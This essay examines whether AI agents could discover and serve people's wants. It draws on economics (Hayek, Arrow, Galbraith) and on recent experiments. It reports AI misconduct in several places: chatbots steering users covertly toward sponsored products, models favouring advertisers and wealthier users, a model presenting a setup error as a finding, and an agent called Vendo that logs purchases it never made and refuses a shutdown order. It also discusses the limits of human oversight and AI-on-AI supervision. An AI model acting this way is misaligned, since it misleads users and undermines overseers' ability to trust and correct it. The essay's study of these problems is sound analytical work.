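The result depends partly on how the model handles additional attributes. People always lie within a distance of 1 from the searcher, so they differ less on each attribute as the number of attributes rises. The variance of a single attribute falls from 1/3 with one attribute to 1/152 with 150, while the variance of a clone's error stays the same, so clones become less informative about every attribute. If their errors shrank in proportion to people's differences, sufficiently accurate clones on a large enough platform could still beat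 two meetings.

Liang acknowledges that clones would do better if a few traits decided the match or predicted the rest. That is probably the case when choosing toothpaste, and less so when choosing a home or a spouse. She also shows that, for any fixed number of attributes, the platform's best match approaches a perfect one as the clones' errors shrink to zero. More accurate clones could therefore overcome the problem, but more candidates could not. Until then, the platform would also favour people who had given it more data, because their clones would be more accurate, even if they were no better suited to the searcher.

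### Meeting a client's standards

Epoch AI, a research group, tested how well AI models could meet its particular standards. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

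In one task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from. It still produced a chart crammed with information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Epoch's staff had never written down everything they liked about their charts, and the model didn't infer these preferences from the examples.

Another failure had less to do with preferences. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important discovery about the models. A researcher needs to know what colleagues would find interesting, but also when a surprising result comes from a mistake in the setup. In the next round, Hong found that newer models fell short too, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

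These results are consistent with the AI's success at designing games. A game had to please a stranger for a minute and earn more than its rivals, whereas Epoch's staff wanted work that fully met their own standards. Meeting those standards is harder however well the worker understands people, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of taste. The comparison does suggest that success with the general public is a poor guide to how well a model will serve one demanding client.

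The range of tasks that need human supervision is shrinking, however. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. People tend to stop supervising a task once the results are reliably good enough, so their involvement may end suddenly in one kind of work while continuing in another.

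### Wants that form in the act of choosing

Economists faced a similar problem long before AI, when they debated whether a socialist government could plan an economy. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that without markets for machines and materials, a planner would have no prices for comparing different ways to use them. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, added that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, such as the shipper who knows which vessel is half empty this week or the shopkeeper who knows which customers are losing patience. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. Hadfield and Koh cite both economists when they warn that AI shoppers' mistakes could make prices less informative.

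Kantorovich's shadow prices partly solve the problem Mises raised, but a planner can calculate them only if it already knows what the final products are worth, and Hayek's argument applies to that information too.

Acemoglu points out that people discover what they want by deciding, and nobody can collect a preference before it has formed. A couple might ask an agent for a house with a garden, then visit a flat by the river and realise that they would give up the garden for it. They also may not know how much they care about a second bathroom until they have to choose between it and a shorter journey to work.

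Better data and models may weaken both arguments. A planner in 1945 had to wait for people to fill in forms, while today's software can learn from purchases, searches and conversations as they happen. In *MALLES*, Wu, Liu and Deng (2026) train language models on purchase records from many kinds of product, so that what the models learn from one kind can help predict demand for another with few records. The paper reports better predictions of what customers buy, and how much, than earlier simulations achieved.

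A preference can be predictable before it forms. An experienced estate agent may guess that a couple will fall in love with a flat before they know it themselves. If software could make such guesses reliably, it could forecast preferences that people don't have yet.

This reply works better against Hayek's point about scattered facts than against the point about choosing. The estate agent can guess well because many earlier couples visited flats and made up their minds, and purchase records are informative for the same reason. If AI agents did most of the shopping, new records would increasingly show what agents had guessed, and models trained on them would learn less about people. A firm that wanted accurate predictions would have to let some customers keep choosing for themselves. Better models might greatly reduce the number of choices people need to make, but the error from training on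 agents' guesses would grow as that number approached zero.

### Known choices and new wants

Predicting what someone will do in a situation they have often faced is different from predicting whether they will like something unlike anything they have tried. Software that has seen a customer buy the same coffee for three years can safely order another bag. An economy run only on predictions of repeated choices would supply people with what they already buy, but would be bad at finding out what else they might enjoy.

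Most of the good results are closer to the first kind. Maier and colleagues' product ideas were new, but they belonged to a category that shoppers know well. Peng and colleagues tested twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed it strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had read about the classic experiment. If so, its success there was closer to remembering a result than to predicting behaviour. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that little is known about whether twins can predict reactions to new advertisements and product claims.

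The computer games are the best evidence on the other side, because the AI designed new games that people enjoyed. But inventing something people turn out to like is different from knowing beforehand who will like it, and the experiment did not test whether the AI could predict which customer would pay for which game. An AI system could be a productive inventor and still depend on buyers to sort its good ideas from its bad ones, much as human entrepreneurs do.

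### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would use real choices with lasting consequences, such as where to live, which course to take or which local project to fund. It would also include products released after the AI system's training ended. The system could use any data that people agreed to share, but it would have to record its predictions before they chose. Researchers would then compare its errors with those of a close friend, a forecast based on demographic facts, and the people's own predictions.

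People don't always make the same choice twice, so a fair test would compare how often an AI system predicts their choices correctly with how often they choose the same way when they face the same decision again. Researchers should report the results separately for people with unusual tastes, because a system can do well on average and still fail completely to predict what a minority wants.

Even if the system's predictions matched people's choices, the researchers would not know whether choosing had changed what people wanted. To find out, they could give a random half of consenting participants what the system predicted they would choose and let the other half choose. A year later, they would ask both groups how satisfied they were and whether they wanted to switch. Some groups would have to live with the predictions for several years, so that the system had no recent choices to learn from.

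If an AI system predicted what people want as well as their own repeated choices do, even for new products and unusual people, and if people who hadn't chosen for themselves were just as satisfied years later as those who had, asking people would add almost no information about what they want. If it predicted well only for familiar purchases, firms could automate the weekly shopping but would still need people to discover new wants. If its predictions were accurate at first but got worse as people stopped choosing, an economy meant to serve people would have to keep asking them what they want, however capable its machines became.

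## Whose wants demand expresses, and how they are shaped

Even with exact knowledge of what everyone wanted, an economy would still need a way to weight each person's wants. Markets weight them by money. Suppose ten people live on an island where machines do all the work. One has $91 to spend and the other nine have $1 each, so one person accounts for 91% of demand.

The island has enough spare energy either to heat a private pool or to run a water filter. Nine islanders would together give all the money they have, $9, for the filter. The tenth, who is rich, offers $10 for the pool, about a ninth of their money, and gets the energy. The sellers have responded to demand as they should, but the bids measure only what people will pay. McAllester concedes that poor people's needs are more pressing and should perhaps count for more than rich people's.

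The same weighting affects how economists measure gains. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would pay and what they actually pay, added up over all buyers. If a change saves the rich islander $5 and costs each of the others 50 cents, consumer surplus rises by 50 cents. In some versions of the model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, an AI shopping assistant raises both the platform's profit and consumer surplus but leaves some buyers worse off.

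Mises defended unequal spending power by arguing that people in a pure market become rich by serving consumers well, so consumers have already approved their extra votes by buying from them. This argument is less convincing when AI serves the consumers. An heir who owns the island's only power station would collect its income without having anticipated anybody's wants.

### What a basic income would repair

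Wages now spread purchasing power among people who own little. If automation ends them, the distribution of demand depends on ownership and transfers. Suppose ten people produce $100 of output, each earns $6 in wages, and one of them also receives the $40 of profit. Machines then take over all the work, output stays the same, and a tax on the owner pays for an equal basic income:

| Arrangement | Owner's income | Everyone else's income | Owner's share of demand |
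|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and profit | $46 | $6 each | 46% |
| Automation, no basic income | $100 | $0 | 100% |
| Automation, basic income of $5 | $55 | $5 each | 55% |
| Automation, basic income of $10 | $10 | $10 each | 10% |

With the $5 payment, most people are only a dollar poorer than when they worked, but the owner now directs more than half of demand. People have equal weight in demand only when the basic income is everyone's only income. The nine could then easily outbid the pool's owner.

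Equal incomes would not make up for unequal needs. Someone who must spend $8 of their $10 on medicine has $2 left, so they have a fifth of a healthy neighbour's influence over what else the island makes. People would still struggle to buy things they can only have together, such as a clean river, because each could wait for the others to pay. And they can't settle how large the basic income should be through their purchases, since its size determines how much each purchase counts.

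### Why voting cannot simply replace prices

Giving each person one vote would remove the weighting by money, but votes may not add up to a consistent answer. Suppose three islanders must choose one project and rank the options like this:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Clinic | School | Ferry |
| Emil | School | Ferry | Clinic |
| Farah | Ferry | Clinic | School |

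Dora and Farah prefer the clinic to the school, Dora and Emil prefer the school to the ferry, and Emil and Farah prefer the ferry to the clinic, so each project loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

Whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result. If the islanders first choose between the clinic and the school, the clinic wins and then loses to the ferry. If they start with the school and the ferry, the school wins and then loses to the clinic. An AI system that chaired the meeting and could predict everyone's rankings could get any of the three projects built without casting a vote or deceiving anybody. Such cycles need not be common, since three voters who rank three options at random produce one in only 1 of 18 cases.

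In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends well beyond majority voting. His theorem, in its usual modern form, concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking without cycles. It sets three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
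- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all three. The Borda count, for example, breaks the second. In the town's earlier choice between a pool, a library and a car park, the library won by 140 points to 120 because forty residents ranked the pool last. If those forty had ranked the car park last instead, the pool would have won by 160 points to 140, even though nobody would have changed their mind about whether they preferred the pool or the library. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues liken the usual way of training language models on people's preferences to a Borda count, so the alternatives that developers include can affect how a model ranks the rest.

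A more intelligent AI system cannot escape the theorem, because the proof covers every possible rule for combining rankings. Any such system has to give up one of the conditions, and choosing which one to give up is a normative decision. Krier's bargaining agents would face the same choice whenever they settled a matter by vote.

Despite the theorem, groups can still make choices that aren't arbitrary. Suppose three people want to spend $10, $20 and $60 on a park, and each prefers amounts closer to their own. Then $20 beats any other amount in a majority vote, and no cycle can arise. The theorem applies only to rules that rely solely on how people rank the options. An AI system with information about how strongly people felt could use Harsanyi's formula instead, though it would still have to compare one person's gains with another's, which markets do in dollars. The theorem also doesn't matter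 when people don't need a common answer, such as when each chooses their own breakfast.

### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Prices and votes both take people's wants as given. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Dependence Effect* (1958) that production partly creates the wants it satisfies, through advertising and through people's desire to keep up with their neighbours. He imagined a man whom demons attack each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Getting the goods would make sense if the man had not created the demons. But if he had, and each purchase stirred them up again, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

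Galbraith attacked the belief that more output is always urgent because people always want more. If making shirts also makes people want them, that desire cannot show that the shirts were needed. He thought rich countries therefore produced too many private goods and neglected public services, which few people advertise.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He accepted that society creates most wants beyond food, shelter and sex, but denied that this makes them unimportant. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, yet novels still matter to the people who read them. Hayek also argued that a producer can influence tastes but not determine them, because its rivals are trying to win over the same customers, who also listen to friends, teachers and critics.

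Hayek was right that a want's origin does not determine its value. But if a seller can make people want whatever it has to sell, its sales no longer show that customers directed production, even if they enjoy what they bought. Hayek's claim that no producer has this much power is empirical, and it is most plausible when people have many independent influences. Someone who asks one AI assistant about food, clothes, holidays and politics has fewer independent influences.

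The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, complains in *From Galbraith to Economic Freedom* that no scientific study has validated Galbraith's analysis. Experiments with AI can now test part of that analysis.

### Steering people who have come to buy

Companies already have a commercial reason to influence what AI assistants recommend. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), Microsoft uses signals from conversations to make ads more relevant, Google uses its AI-generated answers to help select ads, and Meta uses people's interactions with AI to personalise ads.

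In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how well such steering could work. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search page or a chatbot. A computer randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Detection accuracy in the table is the share of books participants named as promoted that really were promoted, with participants who noticed no bias scored as zero.

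| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

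Participants using the persuading chatbot were about six times as likely to choose any given sponsored book as any given unsponsored one, compared with less than 1.2 times for those using the search page. A publisher looking at the chatbot's sales would have learned mostly which books the computer had picked to promote. In a real shop, it would have learned mostly who had paid for promotion, so sellers' money would be directing demand along with buyers' money.

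The chatbots praised sponsored books, but the tactics most closely linked to participants choosing those books were raising doubts about unsponsored books and describing them flatly. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to how often participants chose sponsored books, perhaps because a label identifies a sponsored product but doesn't reveal that a comparison is slanted.

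Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction, which would support Hayek. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and most participants preferred a dollar, so many may not have cared much which book they got. The offer also compared the book with cash rather than with the book they would have chosen without the sales talk. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and by one in the search group.

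Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether models would favour an advertiser over a user, and most did in many of the situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product at almost twice the price in 83% of cases, and GPT 5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored options in 94%. The models also treated users differently according to how well off they seemed, which could add to the inequality already present in people's budgets. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short instruction from the user defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, but users have to suspect a problem and know what to ask for.

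### Demand that nobody feels

When an AI agent makes the purchase itself, sellers can change demand without changing any person's wants. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had models choose from eight similar products in a mock online shop and told them only to pick something suitable for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three favoured the top row of the page, but they favoured different columns, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

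An update to Gemini moved sales from some products to others and switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. If millions of households used that agent, such an update could shift demand just as the shared errors did in the cleaning-robot example. The researchers also had a seller's AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the agents. This raised the product's market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model, though the gain was significant in only a quarter of the experiments.

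These agents were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag, but they had other weaknesses. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so responding quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that ratings, prices and psychological nudges shifted agents' choices substantially, even though agents don't have the limited attention that explains many human biases.

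In Galbraith's example, demons give a man a passion for shirts, so he does want them. But when an agent buys the watch in the top row, its owner may have no particular feeling about watches. Hayek's defence of acquired tastes does not cover that purchase, because nobody has acquired a taste. The remedy may be simpler than changing people's minds, since owners can give the agent more detailed instructions, return the watch or switch to another agent.

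### Persuasion without an opening

Experiments on political persuasion suggest how strong AI's influence can be and what limits it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI compete with professional fundraisers in text conversations. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more.

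In related tests on political opinions, AI was also more persuasive than champion debaters. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much it changed people's opinions better than the number of accurate claims did, so AI doesn't persuade people only by informing them.

These effects faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after one month.

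Persuaders also need an opportunity to make their case. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on universal basic income, the covert campaign would have moved about 1% of votes, an effect they could not distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have moved 21%.

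Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for it had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views shifted no further. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this would risk losing customers.

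This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly remake its users' politics, but it is less reassuring about shopping. Someone who asks an assistant for a book recommendation has already raised the subject, and the recommendation has to persuade them only until they pay. Persuasion can also affect people's actions and opinions separately. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that increased signing most. A purchase may likewise be weak evidence of whether the buyer's wants have changed.

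The evidence therefore supports only part of Galbraith's case. AI can steer people who already want a book toward a particular one, which is enough to make sales a poor guide to what readers would otherwise prefer. None of these experiments shows that AI can make people keep wanting things they would never have wanted without it. Its effects faded, which suggests that it would have to keep persuading them.

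### Whether an AI system's preferences should count

Economists usually assume that every want they count belongs to a human. The first welfare theorem states that, under demanding conditions, competitive markets reach a Pareto-efficient result, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Heating the pool on the island meets this modest standard, because the nine cannot have the filter without depriving the tenth of the pool.

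Elija Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* extends the theorem to economies with autonomous AI. It distinguishes tools, delegates, agents and "welfare subjects", and counts the welfare of only the last two. A system might be a welfare subject because it is sentient, for example. Somebody has to assign each system to a category before trading begins.

Whether an AI system is classed as a tool or a welfare subject can reverse a judgment about efficiency. Suppose an AI system on the island uses five units of energy a day to write essays that nobody reads. If it is a tool, giving the energy to people would benefit them and harm nobody, so the arrangement is inefficient. If it is a welfare subject that wants to write, taking the energy would make it worse off, so the arrangement is efficient.

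The choice matters more if AI systems can copy themselves. If ten people share $100 equally, each has $10. If an AI system that counts as a welfare subject joins them and makes 90 copies of itself, each with the same claim to a basic income, every person and AI system gets less than $1, and people direct less than a tenth of demand. Perrier's later paper, also called *Post-AGI Economies*, lists copying, merging and splitting among the reasons that standard theory may not apply. It also considers AI systems whose preferences change with context, as those of present models often do. An institution would need a stable rule for deciding which of such a system's preferences count before anyone could take its welfare into account.

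Perrier takes no position on whether any AI system is conscious, and the mathematics cannot settle the question. The theorems show what follows once people have decided whose welfare counts, so the market cannot make that decision.

The later paper also makes Galbraith's worry precise. According to the second welfare theorem, a society can reach any efficient distribution by transferring money and then letting people trade, again under strict conditions. Suppose the island pays everyone an equal income on Monday, a seller's AI changes what people want on Tuesday, and they shop on Wednesday. The payments were correct, but people no longer choose what the planners expected. Perrier treats this as a side effect of trade that prices leave out, like pollution. It is harder to price than pollution because economists would normally measure the damage by people's preferences, which the seller has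 changed.

### Evidence that demand is people's own

A better version of the e-book experiment would have people spend their own money and let them exchange what they bought for whatever an assistant without sponsors would have recommended. If steered buyers declined the exchange as often as other buyers did, and bought similar things again months later, the sales talk probably helped them find something they liked. If many switched, it had diverted them. Simulated customers couldn't settle this. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) used them to study whether a shopping agent can steer people through the questions it asks, and it warns against treating the product a model selects as a measure of what a person gains.

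Companies could test Galbraith's theory more directly by not advertising a product, including through AI assistants, in randomly chosen towns for a year. If sales held up, that would suggest that people wanted the product for themselves, as readers want novels. If sales collapsed and people were just as satisfied with what they bought instead, or with buying less, the advertising had been sustaining the want.

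Researchers would also need to record how an assistant persuades people, since honest information changes purchases too. In experiments on finance, health and public policy, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both how often models use manipulative tactics and whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. Auditors could test shopping assistants this way, varying only which product has a sponsor or how wealthy the customer seems.

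Even if each person's purchases perfectly reflected their own wants, total spending might not reflect what most people want. Economists could test this by comparing how production responds to changes in taste among the richest tenth of households and among the poorest half. They should report the response per person as well as per dollar, because production can match spending exactly and still leave nine people out of ten without clean water.

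## Whether human authority over AI agents amounts to control

Even if AI systems knew what everyone wanted and weighed each person's wants fairly, people would direct the economy only if they could make AI agents act on those wants. People might formally keep every power they need for this, including the rights to own agents, instruct them and switch them off, without having control in practice. For example, an owner who has to approve 500 orders in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. If she approves them all because she can't tell which ones are mistakes, the agents are deciding what the firm buys.

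### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that once agents can do most of the work that anyone can measure, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check it. Their model gives every task two costs:

*cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)*

*cost to check = expert's wage × time until the result is clear / expert's experience*

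A task is complex if a good result depends on many things that are hard to measure. If computing power and available knowledge (including public knowledge and a firm's private data) both double, the cost of automating a task falls to a quarter, but the cost of checking the work stays the same. The cost of checking depends largely on how long people must wait to find out whether the work was good. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound, and is responsible for it all that time.

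Experienced people can foresee more results, but they also charge more. Suppose a result takes four hours to become clear. A novice with an experience level of 1 and a wage of $50 an hour needs all four hours to check it, which costs $200. An expert with a level of 4 and a wage of $100 an hour can check it in one hour, for $100. If demand for experts raises that wage to $300, the expert's check costs $300, and the firm may skip it.

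In the model, firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than a worker's wage. They can afford to check it when the cost fits a budget that reflects what the task is worth. Catalini and colleagues name the four possible combinations, shown here with an invented example of each:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone (adding up invoices) | Runaway Risk Zone (planning investments for the next 20 years) |
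| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone (repairing an antique clock) | Pure Tacit Zone (choosing whom to trust with a family business) |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks. Agents can cheaply do 60, people can afford to check 50, and 40 are on both lists. The gap is 10, but agents can do 20 tasks that people can't afford to check, because agents can't yet cheaply do 10 of the tasks people can check. If cheaper computing lets agents do 90 tasks, 45 of them checkable, the gap grows to 40 and the number of unchecked tasks to 45. The gap can be zero while agents do a lot of unchecked work, so it is only a rough measure of the danger.

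An agent that nobody checks may meet its target while defeating the purpose behind it. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting damage a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the firm keeps the gains while the risks fall on everyone. They fear a "Hollow Economy", where measured output grows rapidly but people get less of what they want and have less control.

Their model assumes that unchecked agent work adds nothing to output. This is a severe assumption, since much of that work might be good. Firms can also check a sample. If 2% of 10,000 invoices are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about four errors, enough to alert the firm to a problem. Sampling works much less well for a 20-year investment plan, since the firm makes only one.

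### People at both ends

Catalini and colleagues advise companies to adopt a "sandwich" arrangement, in which people state what they want, machines do the work, and people check the results and take responsibility for them. For example, the owner of a café chain might tell her agents to cut food waste by a tenth without lowering anyone's wages. The agents would change menus and renegotiate with suppliers, and her staff would check the effect on waste and wages before she accepted responsibility for the changes.

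The people at the end of this process do more to keep her in charge than her original instruction does, because without them she wouldn't know whether the agents had cut waste or just stopped recording it.

But Catalini and colleagues think the arrangement is unstable because it reduces the supply of experts it depends on. Experts learn their trade by doing routine work as juniors, and agents now do much of that work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 16% relative to others. The decline is concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work instead of assisting it. This is evidence that young people are losing a way into these occupations. It is too early to know whether there will be fewer experts as a result.

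If the firm never replaces the lost training, the workload of each remaining checker grows quickly. Suppose a firm has 20 senior checkers, two retire each year, and it has stopped training juniors. After five years it has ten. If its agents' output has doubled every year, each remaining checker is responsible for 64 times as much work as before.

The experts who remain also help to replace themselves, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". For example, a firm pays a senior lawyer to record how she spots a bad contract, then trains an agent on the records. It is rational for her to accept, since another lawyer would probably take the money if she refused. In their model, a check becomes ordinary automated work once a machine can do it reliably, which leaves people with the cases nobody has worked out how to measure.

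Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to become more valuable as tools improve, while Catalini and colleagues expect agents to acquire much of that judgment. They also point out that someone who can judge one agent's work well may not have time to judge the work of a hundred. Firms could have other AI systems do the checking, but an agent and its checker may miss the same errors. A firm that skips checks may also undercut one that pays for them, which adds to the competitive pressure to delegate.

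They describe several ways to keep people's checks effective. Better monitoring tools could summarise an agent's behaviour so that an expert can assess it quickly. Trainees could practise on simulated cases to gain the experience that junior jobs used to provide. Developers could build agents that switch to cautious behaviour when supervision fails. Governments could fund shared tools for checking and make firms liable for harm.

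Liability makes firms careful only if they can pay for the harm they cause. Suppose skipping checks saves a firm $100,000 a year but creates a 1% chance of $50 million in harm to others, an expected loss of $500,000. A firm that must pay for all the harm will keep the checks, but a firm with only $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is $50,000 and it will skip them. Compulsory insurance could fix this if insurers can judge the risk, which is why Catalini and colleagues want standard incident reports and auditable records of what agents do.

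### Understanding in one direction

Checking also assumes that a person given enough time could understand what an agent has done. Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) questions this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Kansas City Federal Reserve's annual symposium at Jackson Hole. Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one party knows something the other doesn't. A used-car dealer may know that the brakes are worn, but a buyer would understand this at once if told. Brunnermeier worries about "asymmetric understanding", where people cannot translate how an agent makes decisions into any concepts they have, while the agent can learn how people think and respond.

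His main example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake, but that helped it win. A human supervisor with a veto over AlphaGo's moves might well have blocked it. Supervisors who are wrong in this way often enough may stop using their veto, even though they still have it.

Good results can also hide a problem. Brunnermeier imagines a trading system that developers train on data from decades of falling interest rates. The developers want it to earn good returns for the risk it takes, but it learns to hold investments that gain when rates fall. While rates keep falling, the results look good to its owners. They discover the problem when rates rise, perhaps after giving the system far more money to manage.

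He says people understand something well enough to answer a question if more accurate information about its inner workings would not significantly change their answer. A café owner may understand her ordering agent well enough to know that she won't run out of milk this week, even if she doesn't know how it forecasts sales. She may not understand it well enough to know what it would do if her main supplier went bankrupt. This definition makes the demand for understanding more reasonable, because she needs to understand the consequences of her choices but can ignore most of how the agent works.

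Brunnermeier calls kill switches "partly an illusion" and wants separate markets that preserve a human fallback. A switch is of little use to people who can't tell when to press it or who have nothing to replace the agents with. A city that relied on agents for all its food deliveries could turn them off, but it would soon turn them back on because it would need the food.

He presents all this as a scenario to prepare for, and thinks AI's advantages in finance probably outweigh the dangers. The claim that AI understands people also needs qualifying, because the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were poor at telling one person from another. AI may have more of an advantage in predicting crowds, such as how traders will react to a central bank's announcement. People can also learn something about how an AI system makes decisions by varying the system's inputs and watching how its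 decisions change. Brunnermeier recommends this over trusting the system's own explanation, which may not match the process that produced the decision.

### Shops with an AI in charge

A few small businesses already show how authority over AI managers works in practice. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. People chose its goal, and its first instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make profits by stocking popular products and to avoid bankruptcy. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling metal cubes below cost.

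Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Weeks with losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also gave Claudius no means to pay, so it had to ask a person before buying anything. Both limits changed what the shop did, which is good evidence of control on a small scale.

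Anthropic had less success when it used one AI system to supervise another. It gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many as it refused. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, as Catalini and colleagues would expect.

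People had to step in repeatedly. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security job at below the minimum wage, and announced that an employee had been elected chief executive when the vote was only about what to name Cash. Anthropic's staff could correct these mistakes because they were easy to understand and there was only one small business to watch.

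Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners of Andon Market gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, while people greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a lead agent in each Andon business, with other agents for purchasing, logistics and customer messages. Agents may therefore outnumber the two full-time workers Luna hired.

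Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson says these businesses have no human "decision-makers". That is true of daily management, but people chose the aim and supplied the money. Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, though the company qualifies this with "for now".

Shoppers have also kept some influence. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (September 2026) describes a shop with no customers that is losing money fast. Mises argued that consumers direct businesses through such losses, though the owners may pay to keep an interesting experiment open long after an ordinary shop would have closed.

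Before a conference, Fortune's journalists tested another Andon agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies. Given more requests than it could handle, it recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the event. A manager who relied on its records would have believed the work was done. One journalist told Vendo to shut itself down and hand over to a human, and it refused. Whether that refusal shows a loss of human control depends on whether the journalist had the authority to give the order. A shop assistant shouldn't close the shop because a customer says so, but an agent that refused its owner's order to shut down would take away one of the owner's basic powers.

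### A goal is not a set of limits

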